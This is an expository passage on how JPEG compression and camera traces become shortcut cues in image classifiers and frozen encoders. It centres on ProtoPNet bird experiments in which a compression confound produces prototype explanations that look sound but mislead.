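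The researchers trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and measured its performance on each class during the first 500 training steps. It learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that band contained only the finest patterns. The class with the fixed pattern generally came next. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues report that three other networks also learned the single-band class first. So classifiers begin with whatever separates a class most clearly, which is not always a coarse pattern and could include the fine detail that JPEG removes.

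Wang and colleagues then removed two of the four bands from the test images. In two datasets, the network's accuracy on the class containing all frequencies stayed about the same, so it did not need the whole spectrum to recognise that class. In the other two, accuracy on that class fell by about 9 and 18 percentage points.

For real photographs, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zebra images had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images were weak at almost all frequencies. The networks learned both classes faster than most other classes. To find the frequencies that mattered for each class, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from the test images and recorded how much the loss increased. They then made a filter that kept only the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect on a class and applied it to images of every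 class.

With the zebra filter, ResNet18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% in the unfiltered images. It also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2%. Wang and colleagues take this combination as a sign of a *frequency shortcut*, a small set of frequencies that leads the network to a particular class whatever the picture shows. Container ships showed the same pattern, but most classes did not. With the wagon filter, for instance, the network recognised no wagons.

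Larger networks did not reliably avoid the problem. ResNet50 depended less than smaller networks on a few frequencies to recognise zebras, but more to recognise airliners. Altering the training images in various ways removed some frequency shortcuts and created others.

These findings apply only partly to JPEG, because stripes are a property of zebras, whereas compression is not a property of any plant. One of the tests is also open to question. Wang and colleagues showed their networks drawings, sculptures and other depictions of horses, and counted "zebra" as the right answer because the two animals have similar shapes. ResNet18 gave that answer for only 3% of the horses, but a person who looks for stripes would reject it too. The result does show that the network relied on texture. Stojnić and colleagues point out that research on frequency shortcuts has not considered image processing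 as a possible cause, so some of the differences between classes in ImageNet-10 might come from how the image files were prepared.

### Forensic tasks and object recognition

In some tasks, compression and other processing traces are legitimate evidence. Forensic investigators use them to find out which camera took a photograph or whether someone has altered it. In 2020, Mandelli and colleagues found that shifting the JPEG grid harmed camera identification but not object recognition. They also compared quality factors.

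The researchers trained the same four network designs on two forensic tasks and two ordinary ones. The forensic tasks were identifying the camera model and distinguishing photographs from generated images. The ordinary tasks were recognising 16 categories from ImageNet and 20 from LSUN, another image collection. For each design and task, they trained one version on the original images and others with half of the training images compressed at a chosen quality factor between 50 and 99. They then tested every version on images compressed at each of the six quality factors in that range.

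Camera identification accuracy depended heavily on the match between training and test images. Without compressed training images, accuracy could be below 0.2. Including images compressed at quality 50 could raise it above 0.85. Training at quality 50 also gave fairly even results across all the test settings, whereas training at quality 99 was little better than training on the originals. Accuracy on ordinary vision tasks varied much less, and Mandelli and colleagues conclude that researchers can almost ignore JPEG compression when they train networks for those tasks.

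That conclusion depends on the design of the experiment. The networks had the same architectures and initial weights in all four tasks, so these can't explain the difference. But the researchers linked neither the quality factor nor the grid position to the object category. When compression does predict the category, object recognition becomes more like a forensic task.

### What frozen encoders retain

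Many classifiers now start from an encoder that someone else trained, and their developers may not know how its training images were compressed. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 such encoders without changing them. Eleven were *supervised*, trained on ImageNet's class labels. Twelve were *self-supervised*, trained without labels to match altered versions of the same image. The other 24 were *vision-language* encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, trained to match images with their captions.

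The six JPEG settings in these tests combined quality factors of 75, 85 and 95 with either 4:2:0 chroma subsampling or full colour resolution (Ramos and colleagues, supplement). All six are common and fairly mild. The researchers compressed each training image with one of the six, chosen at random, and passed it through the encoder. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the resulting vector. Because the choice was random, the classifier could not infer the setting from the picture's content.

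The best of the vision-language encoders that exceeded 80% accuracy was built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. Supervised encoders with that design also did well, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Information about the researchers' compression survived even though the ImageNet photographs had usually been compressed already, and each encoder's standard preparation typically shrank and cropped the images afterwards.

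A linear classifier shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the information affects object recognition. To check for that effect, Ramos and colleagues ran their nearest-neighbour test with five arrangements of compression in the reference set. They used the ten nearest neighbours for ImageNet and the single nearest for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of each arrangement. Suppose the most similar reference image of the right class has a similarity of 0.60 to the test image, and the most similar image of a wrong class has 0.55. Suppose sharing the test image's JPEG setting adds 0.08 to a reference image's similarity.

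| Arrangement | Images of the right class | Images of other classes | Similarity, right class | Similarity, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | Same setting as the test image | Same setting | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| All-diff | Different setting | Different setting | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Pos-same | Same setting | Different setting | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Neg-same | Different setting | Same setting | 0.60 | 0.63 |
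| Uniform | Random settings | Random settings | Up to 0.68 | Up to 0.63 |

The correct class leads by 0.05 when all the reference images share one setting, whether or not the test image has that setting. Its lead grows to 0.13 in the pos-same arrangement, but the wrong class leads in neg-same. When settings are random, about a sixth of the images in every class have the same setting as the test image, so no class has a systematic advantage.

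The measured results followed this pattern. Accuracy changed considerably for the most sensitive encoders in the pos-same and neg-same arrangements, but was typically only slightly below the all-same baseline in the all-diff and uniform arrangements. A test that compressed all the test images differently from the reference images would therefore have made these encoders look robust. JPEG compression had a larger effect than sharpening or resizing, and the interpolation method used for resizing hardly mattered.

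In their published paper, Ramos and colleagues show the ten nearest neighbours that a vision-language ConvNeXt encoder finds for one photograph. Four were of the right class in the all-same arrangement, eight in the pos-same arrangement and two in the neg-same arrangement. The researchers chose this encoder because it was among the most affected, so the example illustrates the mechanism rather than a typical effect. Stojnić and colleagues later found that the overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet differed by 2.7 percentage points between the pos-same and neg-same arrangements.

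The two class-dependent arrangements are artificial, since each test image needs its own version of the reference set. Ramos and colleagues call them extreme but argue that similar cases could arise for particular images in practice. A mixed-source dataset could easily produce one. If a species' photographs usually come from the museum archive but one comes through the photo-sharing site, that photograph's compression matches that of the wrong classes.

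### Camera traces

Encoders also retain information about the camera. To separate the camera's effect from that of the photographs' content, Ramos and colleagues assembled PairCams, a set of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Nearly all the smartphones date from 2018 or later, and the digital cameras from 2014 or earlier.

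Each encoder was given one photograph from a pair and had to find the other, which was taken with a different type of camera. This should be easy, because the two pictures are almost identical. In one version of the test, all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the correct picture. In the second version, they came from the same type as the given photograph. Every encoder did worse in the second version. The vision-language encoders lost most, and an encoder that was almost perfect in the first version could fall below 85%. The shared camera type had made the encoder represent pictures of different things as more similar than two pictures of the same thing.

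This test shows that the combined differences between a phone and an older camera can mislead an encoder in the same way as compression alone. It does not isolate the effect of JPEG, because the two devices differ in their lenses, sensors, noise reduction and sharpening as well as in their compression.

The researchers also collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with recorded camera settings, and trained linear classifiers to predict those settings. A wedding photographer may use similar settings all day, so an encoder that recognises weddings could seem to recognise the camera. To reduce this risk, Ramos and colleagues kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate and masked 95% of each picture, leaving only a border. A linear classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, with more than 20% accuracy for every vision-language encoder and more than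 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance.

Self-supervised encoders revealed more about the camera in this version of the experiment than in the original. The published paper by Ramos and colleagues used a 90% mask and reported that these encoders revealed less about the camera than most vision-language encoders. The later version used the same crop size for all encoders and applied the mask after cropping. The gaps between the groups then narrowed, and self-supervised encoders gave the best results for some camera settings. The claim that they retain little information about the camera is therefore weaker than it first appeared, although they were still among the least affected by the camera when used to search for matching pictures.

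Stojnić and colleagues tested whether a link between cameras and content causes this sensitivity. They drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from a large collection of captioned web images, grouped the captions into topics, and varied how strongly the topics correlated with camera manufacturer and exposure settings (Cramér's V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). They then trained vision-language encoders on each set and repeated the PairCams test. The encoders trained with the strongest correlation were the most easily misled by camera type and the worst at recognising objects.

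### Why self-supervised encoders are affected less

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the difference between the groups comes largely from *augmentation*, the random alteration of images during training. Self-supervised training alters each picture in two different ways and rewards the network for giving both versions similar vectors. The alterations typically include changing colours, converting to grey and blurring. Blurring only one version changes much of the fine detail that reveals compression, so a network that relied on this detail would be worse at matching the two. CLIP and similar encoders learn without such strong alterations, and they can use anything in an image that helps to identify its caption.

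The researchers tested the explanation by training a CLIP-style encoder on 15 million captioned photographs, with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. They did this once from scratch and once starting from an encoder already trained on a larger collection. According to the supplement by Ramos and colleagues, these augmentations made a linear classifier much less accurate at identifying the processing, and processing had much less influence on object recognition. Their effect on camera information was smaller and less consistent.

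Augmentation does not fully explain how much information about JPEG compression an encoder retains. SigLIP retains less than some other vision-language encoders, although its training did not include heavy augmentation. Ramos and colleagues could not identify the cause with certainty, because many encoders were trained on private datasets with undisclosed training details, and retraining them would be expensive.

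Self-supervised encoders can also rely on compression traces. They are trained to match two versions of a picture, which, as Stojnić and colleagues point out, come from the same file. The versions therefore share the file's compression history, which can help the network match them unless the alterations hide it.

### Random and class-dependent compression

In 2026, Stojnić and colleagues published ImageNet experiments on the question that the 2025 study left open. They used 22 JPEG settings, which combined eleven quality factors, from 75 to 95 in steps of two, with two kinds of chroma subsampling. Neighbouring settings were therefore more alike than those in the earlier tests.

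When the researchers assigned these settings at random, a linear classifier applied to the trained network could identify JPEG settings barely better than chance. It did worse than with a network trained on the original ImageNet, whose files have a weak natural correlation between compression and class. As the researchers strengthened the artificial correlation, the settings became easier to identify and the gap between the pos-same and neg-same arrangements grew. Two transformer networks showed the same trend as ResNet50.

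Random recompression also exposes the network to every class at many JPEG settings, which may train it to ignore the setting. A network trained on data with only one setting might therefore not be as insensitive. But the random condition contained all 22 settings and still produced an insensitive network, so varied compression alone is not enough to create the shortcut.

Networks trained with the artificial correlation between JPEG compression and class also became more sensitive to resizing, which had no artificial link to the classes. Linear classifiers could also identify the camera manufacturer and aperture more accurately from these networks' vectors. The networks had evidently learned to use fine traces in general, so a compression confound in the training data can make a classifier vulnerable to other changes in how images are prepared.

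How a dataset mixes its sources also matters. In one version of the experiment, each class had its own JPEG setting, applied to the same share of its images. In another, some classes had their own setting for all their images, and the other classes had random settings. The second version seemed to make the networks more sensitive. It is closer to a dataset whose collector took whole classes from one source, and to the bird dataset in which Hoffmann and colleagues compressed every image in half of the classes.

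## A prototype network trained on compressed and clean bird photographs

Hoffmann and colleagues ran their bird experiment on ProtoPNet, a *prototype network*, which classifies an image by how closely its patches match learned example patches, called prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* as a classifier designed to show the reasons for its decisions. For example, it might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head resembles that of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training photograph.

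### From photograph to patch vectors

Both studies used CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224×224 pixels. The first part of ProtoPNet, the *backbone*, consists of the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-34, already trained on ImageNet. Two small extra layers follow, and their output is a 7×7 grid of vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1.

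Each of the 49 vectors describes one patch of the photograph. Each patch corresponds to a grid cell of 32×32 pixels, although the backbone also uses pixels around that cell. If the image has not been resized since compression, a cell contains 16 JPEG blocks. Every patch vector can therefore carry information about compression, whether the patch shows an eye, a wing or sky.

A prototype is a vector the same length as a patch vector. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. ProtoPNet compares every prototype with every patch vector, so one photograph requires 98,000 comparisons.

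### The similarity score

For a patch vector $\mathbf z$ and a prototype $\mathbf p$, the similarity score is

$$s(\mathbf z,\mathbf p)=\ln\frac{\lVert\mathbf z-\mathbf p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert\mathbf z-\mathbf p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The term $\lVert\mathbf z-\mathbf p\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the vectors, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The score approaches zero as this distance grows. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the vectors are identical. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the highest possible score is 9.21. Hoffmann and colleagues print the formula without the squares, although they report using the same setup.

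Suppose the vectors had only three entries and the prototype was (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). For a nearby patch vector, (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02, and the score is ln(1.02/0.0201), or 3.93. For a distant one, (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), the squared distance is 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 1.14, and the score is 0.63.

Real scores can be similar in size. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 against one from the Brewer's sparrow. With the same $\varepsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

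For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, a step called *max-pooling*. This score measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the photograph. The software can also enlarge the 7×7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draw a rectangle around the best match. A user then sees that part of the photograph, the training patch it matched and the score.

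The final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by learned weights and adds the results for each species. In another published example, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a head prototype and 4.392 against a wing prototype of its species. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 to the woodpecker total. The softmax function then converts the totals for all 200 species into probabilities.

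### How training ties prototypes to photographs

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes, while the final-layer weights stay fixed at 1 between a species and its own prototypes and −0.5 between a species and the prototypes of other species. The training objective adds two terms to the classification error. The *cluster cost* is low when every photograph has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes, and the *separation cost* is low when the photograph's patches are far from other species' prototypes.

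A compression confound can help reduce the separation cost. If the patch vectors encode compression, the patches of every heavily compressed species move away from the prototypes of all lightly compressed species at once. The objective does not require this distance to come from differences between the birds.

The next stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of the same species, so that each prototype corresponds to a real patch that a user can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement doesn't change sufficiently confident predictions if the prototypes move only a little.

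Finally, the program adjusts the weights in the last layer, pushing those between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the evidence for a species comes mostly from its own prototypes. Chen and colleagues found that, on the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes.

If every training photograph of a species in a mixed-source dataset is heavily compressed, projection takes all ten of the species' prototypes from those photographs. How closely an image matches one of these prototypes can then depend on compression as well as on the bird.

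### The JPEG experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all their photographs at quality 20. They left the photographs of the other 100 species clean, with no added compression. They trained three networks, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones, and otherwise followed the original training procedure. Each network therefore had 1,000 prototypes from compressed photographs and 1,000 from clean ones.

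The bird dataset resembles the botanist's dataset but is twice the size. Unlike the earlier example with two plant species, it contains no photographs with the "wrong" compression, so Cramér's V between compression and species is 1. The best possible classifier would use compression to narrow the choice from 200 species to 100.

Training was fairly short, with eleven passes through a dataset containing 40 altered copies of each photograph. The researchers adjusted the whole network only in the last six passes. The ImageNet backbones may already have responded to compression before this training, as the frozen encoders in later studies did.

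To see whether compression affected the similarity scores, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed test photographs of the species whose training photographs had been compressed, using the same method. When a network classified one correctly, they noted the prototype with the highest score, then gave the network the original photograph and recorded that prototype's score again. People can hardly tell the two versions apart, but in the published examples the score was much lower for the original.

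Lost detail cannot explain this drop, because the original photograph contains more detail than the compressed one. The drop is also unlikely to be caused by clean images being unfamiliar in general, since the training data included clean photographs of half of the species. However, the network was not trained on clean photographs of these particular species.

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured accuracy on the whole test set, once with the photographs of the same 100 species compressed and once with all the original photographs. The table compares the results with those of ProtoPNets they trained on the original dataset.

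| Backbone | Trained and tested on originals | Trained with 100 species compressed, tested with the same compression | Trained with 100 species compressed, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

The networks trained with the confound lost between 31 and 36 percentage points when the test photographs no longer had the added compression.

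### What the totals imply for the compressed species

The published figures combine all 200 species, which hides how badly the networks did on the compressed ones. Both test sets contain the same photographs of the 100 clean species, so the networks' accuracy on those species can't change, and the whole loss comes from the compressed species. If the two groups have equal numbers of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by twice the overall loss. For ResNet-18, that is 2 × 35.44, or about 71 percentage points.

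The accuracy that remained on these species can only be estimated. Suppose that ResNet-18 did equally well on both halves of the compressed test set, with 80.19% on each. Its accuracy on the original photographs of the compressed species would then be

$$2\times 44.75\%-80.19\%\approx 9.3\%$$

The same calculation gives about 10% for ResNet-34 and 18% for VGG-19.

The assumption of equal accuracy may be wrong, since strong compression removes detail and could make the compressed half harder to classify. If ResNet-18 scored only 75% on that half, it must have scored 85.4% on the clean half, and its estimated accuracy on the original photographs of the compressed species drops to about 4%. Even if it classified every compressed photograph correctly, it needed 60.4% on the clean half to reach its overall accuracy, so it scored at most 29% on those originals.

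A classifier that assumed every clean photograph showed a species from the clean half would score 0% on this half and about 40% overall. ResNet-18 scored close to that, at 44.75%. It most likely mistook most of these birds for similar species from the clean half, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not report which species the networks wrongly chose.

### Why the confound raised accuracy

With compression in the test set, all three networks scored 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points higher than those trained on the original photographs. Strong compression makes the birds harder to see, so the gain must come from the correlation between compression and the label.

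Many errors in bird classification involve species that look alike, such as clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrows. A random draw puts any two species in different halves with probability 100/199, or about 50%. The network can then use compression to separate the pair even if it cannot distinguish the birds.

ResNet-18 misclassified 24.25% of the photographs after ordinary training. If half of these errors were between species from different halves, and compression had corrected all of those, accuracy would have risen by roughly 12 percentage points, to about 88%. The actual gain was 4.4 points, a little over a third of that. Ruling out one wrong species does not guarantee the right answer, because a third species from the correct half may look similar too. The detail lost to compression would also have reduced the gain.

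### Why the top prototypes change places

For one photograph per backbone, Hoffmann and colleagues checked whether removing the compression changed which prototypes scored highest. They plotted the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for the compressed version together with the same prototypes' scores for the original, and then did the reverse. The top prototypes for one version generally did not stay at the top for the other, so removing the compression did not simply lower all the similarity scores in proportion, which would have left a user with much the same explanation.

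The similarity formula shows how such a reordering can occur. Suppose each vector in the earlier example had a fourth entry, equal to 0.9 for heavy compression and 0.4 for none. A mismatch in compression then adds 0.25 to the squared distance. Real networks spread this information over many entries, but the effect on the distance is similar. The table gives invented distances from the compressed and clean versions of a test photograph to three prototypes.

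| Prototype | Squared distance from the bird alone | Score, compressed photograph | Score, original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right species, from a compressed photograph | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1.55 |
| Lookalike, from a clean photograph | 0.06 | 1.44 | 2.87 |
| Very different bird, from a clean photograph | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The network scores the correct species clearly higher than the lookalike when the photograph is compressed, but scores the lookalike higher when it is clean. The bird's own features match the correct species better in both cases.

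The formula also makes close matches especially sensitive. The mismatch lowers the first prototype's score by 2.38 but changes the score of the third, which was already far away, by only 0.09. The software shows users the prototypes with the highest scores, so a change in compression can affect the displayed matches most.

### Compressing training photographs at random

As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks in which every training image, whatever its species, had a 50% chance of compression at quality 20. They tested these networks on the same two test sets:

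| Backbone | All photographs original | 100 species compressed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.32% | 74.70% | 1.62 |
| ResNet-34 | 77.70% | 76.58% | 1.12 |
| VGG-19 | 76.30% | 74.59% | 1.71 |

The gap between the test sets shrank to less than two percentage points, and the networks now did better on the originals, as one would expect if compression affected accuracy only by removing detail.

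These figures also help to distinguish the effect of lost detail from that of the shortcut. For ResNet-18, the overall difference of 1.62 points implies that compression lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the affected photographs. In the network trained with the confound, compression raised accuracy on the same photographs by about 71 points.

Compared with ordinary training, random compression raised accuracy on the original photographs by 0.6 points for ResNet-18 and lowered it by 0.1 for VGG-19 and 1.9 for ResNet-34. These results hardly support Hoffmann and colleagues' claim that countermeasures make ProtoPNets more robust but less accurate. Adversarial training, which they used in a separate experiment against faint, deliberately designed noise, reduced accuracy more, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18. On the partly compressed test set, random compression did lower ResNet-18's accuracy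 from 80.19% to 74.70%, but the higher figure had depended on the shortcut.

The similarity scores improved less completely. The top prototypes' scores changed much less erratically between the two versions of a photograph, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that the problem remained. They again show one photograph per backbone, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown. Some change is reasonable because compression at quality 20 alters the picture.

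The description implies that the researchers applied random compression to the original dataset, which had clean photographs of every species. Many developers lack such a dataset. The botanist, for example, has only heavily compressed files for 50 of her species. If she compressed half of her training images at random, the remaining clean images would all show species from the museum archive, so a clean image would still rule out every species from the photo-sharing site. The experiment shows that a network does not learn the shortcut when compression is independent of species, but not that random compression can repair a dataset in which the two are already linked.

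### How much the experiment establishes

The accuracy results are the strongest evidence. If about half of the 11,788 photographs were in the test set, the standard error from random sampling would be less than one percentage point, while the losses were over 30. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one network per backbone, but differences between training runs are unlikely to matter much, since Chen and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points across three runs of ProtoPNet. Hoffmann and colleagues also chose the version that did best on the test set, which may have made the reported accuracy slightly too high but cannot account for the size of the loss.

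The evidence from similarity scores is weaker. The researchers say the additional examples in their appendix are ones where the experiment succeeded, and they do not report how often the score stayed the same or rose. For their adversarial noise experiment, by contrast, they calculated success rates on 200 photographs. The accuracy results make it very likely that scores changed for many photographs, but they do not show that the published examples are typical.

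The text reports no test in which a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs had to classify compressed ones. Such a test would have shown how much compression at quality 20 harms a network that has neither seen it nor learned to associate it with particular species. The results for networks trained with random compression provide some of this information, but only for artefacts the networks had seen in training.

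Hoffmann and colleagues also did not train ordinary classifiers with the same backbones on the partly compressed dataset, so their experiment cannot show whether prototypes make a network more or less dependent on compression. In later ImageNet experiments, Stojnić and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in networks without prototypes, which suggests that the backbone is enough to produce it.

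The confound was also artificial and as strong as possible. The researchers compressed every photograph in half of the classes at a low quality factor. The loss of 71 points is therefore not an estimate of the loss for datasets with milder compression or a weaker link between compression and class.

The paper does not specify whether the researchers compressed the photographs before or after cropping and resizing them. If they compressed them afterwards, the JPEG grid would have reached the network largely intact, which is less likely with large photographs from the web.

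### Later robustness tests

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication that links compression to the classes of a prototype network. Later work has mostly tested whether prototypes stay the same when a test image is altered. These tests measure stability, not whether a network would learn a shortcut present in its training data.

Nauta and Seifert (2023) review such tests in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*. They note that stability is especially important when data come from sources whose images differ slightly. The results they collected vary with the alteration and the network. After cropping or rotation, ProtoPNet matched test images to different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, kept the same ones. In another study, large changes to brightness,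 contrast, colour and perspective lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy only slightly.

The classification task may also affect which alterations matter. *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification* (2023) reports that changes in hue reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy more than any other alteration tested, while moderate changes in brightness and saturation did little harm. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a bird prototype for which hue mattered more than shape. Cameras and websites can change both colour and compression, so a test that varies only one may miss a difference between sources.

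Two other studies deliberately altered inputs or models to mislead prototype networks, but neither examined compression. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars, and the classifier still identified birds with 85% accuracy. They credit Hoffmann and colleagues with being the first to question whether networks designed to be interpretable are also safer. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tests an audio version of ProtoPNet. Its prototypes became unstable under moderate attacks, and adversarial training made them more stable.

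Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) made the most relevant later comparison in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They trained ProtoPNet and two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, on four datasets, including the bird photographs. Both successors can share prototypes between classes. PIP-Net's backbone is also trained to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of an image. The researchers then changed the test images slightly and measured how far the prototypes' scores, positions and ranking shifted, and how the predictions were affected.

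PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in score and position. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on a dataset with only ten kinds of animal than on datasets with about 200 bird species or car models. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet tends to rely on simpler features when the task is easier. Removing prototypes that seemed to represent background hardly improved the stability of ProtoPNet's predictions. The same pruning would probably not remove a compression shortcut, because compression affects the bird as much as the background.

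These results provide little evidence about JPEG in particular. The researchers compressed the test images at quality 90, a mild setting, and changed brightness, contrast, colour, noise and sharpness at the same time. They did not measure the effect of each change separately, and blurring an image could hide some traces of compression.

PIP-Net's stability also does not show that it would have avoided the shortcut in the bird experiment. Like the self-supervised encoders described earlier, it learns by matching two versions of the same file, which can share traces of compression. Later training on the species labels can still link those traces to particular species. Compressing the two versions at different settings would favour features that do not depend on compression, unless the file was already so heavily compressed that both versions kept the same traces.

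## What explanations show and hide when the cue is compression

In the bird experiment, the explanations for the compressed test photographs looked sound. The software showed part of a bird, a similar part from a training photograph and a high similarity score. Most of the correct answers for these species depended on compression, but a user could not have learned this from the display. Hoffmann and colleagues used this result in a broader argument about when people can learn anything from explanations based on similarity.

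### The argument from resemblance

The argument starts from a definition of interpretability. An interpretable system describes its decisions simply enough for a person to understand, in terms that mean something to that person. Hoffmann and colleagues add that the description must match the model's internal reasoning. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing a patch of the test image beside a prototype and presenting the two as similar.
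2. This informs a person only if the person and the network find the same patches similar, for the same reasons.
3. People and networks sometimes disagree about which patches are similar.
4. The explanation can therefore mislead.

The description of the display is accurate, but Hoffmann and colleagues formalise only part of the condition for informing a person, namely that a ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar if and only if a human does. The requirement that the reasons also match appears in their appendix, and it matters more for compression. Suppose the botanist tests her network only on photographs compressed in the same way as its training images. Her judgements might match the network's on every pair of patches, because photographs of one species share both their leaf shape and their compression, but she would still be wrong to conclude that the network relies on leaf shape alone.

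An explanation also does not require perfect agreement. A beginner can learn from an ornithologist's comparisons even though the two judge birds differently. The displayed similarity only needs to rest on properties that the user could identify from the picture. The argument still holds under this weaker condition, because few users would identify compression.

The evidence for disagreement comes from two experiments. In one, Hoffmann and colleagues added faint noise designed to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. The noise changed pixel values by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The researchers tried to move the best match of each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded with at least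 one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34. Adversarial training lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. Someone has to design such noise for a particular network, so the experiment shows that severe disagreement is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

The JPEG experiment needs no attacker. Removing the compression lowered the similarity scores, although the photographs looked much the same. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether viewers could see a difference, and a careful viewer might notice the ringing at quality 20. But anyone would recognise the same bird in both versions, and users rely on that kind of similarity when they read the explanation.

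Other prototype networks show similar disagreements. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, studied a design that turns its prototypes back into images instead of using patches from training images. They set up a handwritten-digit task to show that such a network can classify accurately and display prototypes that look like a 0, even though it processes them internally more like a 1.

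*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) found problems with prototypes without manipulating anything. One ProtoPNet prototype showed the neck of a rusty blackbird, but its best matches in test photographs ranged from the neck to the eyes and beak. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and even whole vehicles. Participants in the user study did not consider many of the prototypes useful.

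There is therefore good evidence that the explanation *can* mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also write that flaws in explanations of bird images are easy to detect, and worry more about medical images. A flaw is easy to detect when the explanation matches a head to a stomach, but not when the cue is compression, because a user who sees two matching heads has no reason to suspect a flaw.

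### Is the network or the dataset at fault?

One could argue that the network learned a real pattern in the dataset, and that the fault lies with whoever assembled the data. Compression separated 100 species from the other 100 without exception, and training rewarded any use of that difference. The images and labels alone are not enough to show that a cue is illegitimate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

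This is a fair account of the learning, but the explanation is still flawed. People want explanations partly so they can find faults in the data, and a faithful one would have revealed the role of compression even if using it had been legitimate. Hoffmann and colleagues make this narrower complaint when they write that the mechanism does not meaningfully communicate the importance of the artefacts.

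The defender can better reply that the similarity score did reflect compression, since it fell when the compression was removed, and that the prototype patch came from a compressed photograph, so its artefacts were on the screen too. But a user normally sees one score for one version of a photograph, and cannot tell how much of a score of 3.93 comes from the beak and how much from the compression. The score accurately reflects the model's calculation, but the user wrongly infers from the pictures that the beak produced it.

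### Why a location is not enough

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a decision, but not which property of those parts mattered. When the cue is a small, distinctive object, its location is usually enough to identify it. Suppose photographs of harmless moles often show a coloured plaster beside the mole, while photographs of dangerous ones do not. If a heat map highlights the plaster, or a prototype is cut from it, a dermatologist can guess the problem at once, then cover the plaster to see whether the prediction changes.

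Compression has no such location. To see the effect, divide an image into 49 cells and suppose that a bird's head, which fills four cells, contributes 60% of the evidence for a decision. The other 40% comes either from a copyright tag in one corner cell or from compression spread evenly over the whole image:

| | Each head cell | Corner cell | Each other cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and tag | 15% | 40% | 0% |
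| Head and compression | 15.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

In the explanation map for the image with the tag, the tag is the brightest spot. In the map for the image where the cue is compression, only the head stands out, although compression contributed just as much to that prediction as the tag did to the other.

Real compression traces are less even, which may make the heat map more misleading. Ringing occurs near sharp edges, so if the network relied on it, the map might highlight the bird's outline and suggest that the network had learned the bird's shape. Block edges are easiest to detect in smooth areas, so if the network relied on them, the map might highlight the sky and suggest a background shortcut. The map would correctly locate the cue in both cases, but a reader would probably draw the wrong conclusion from it.

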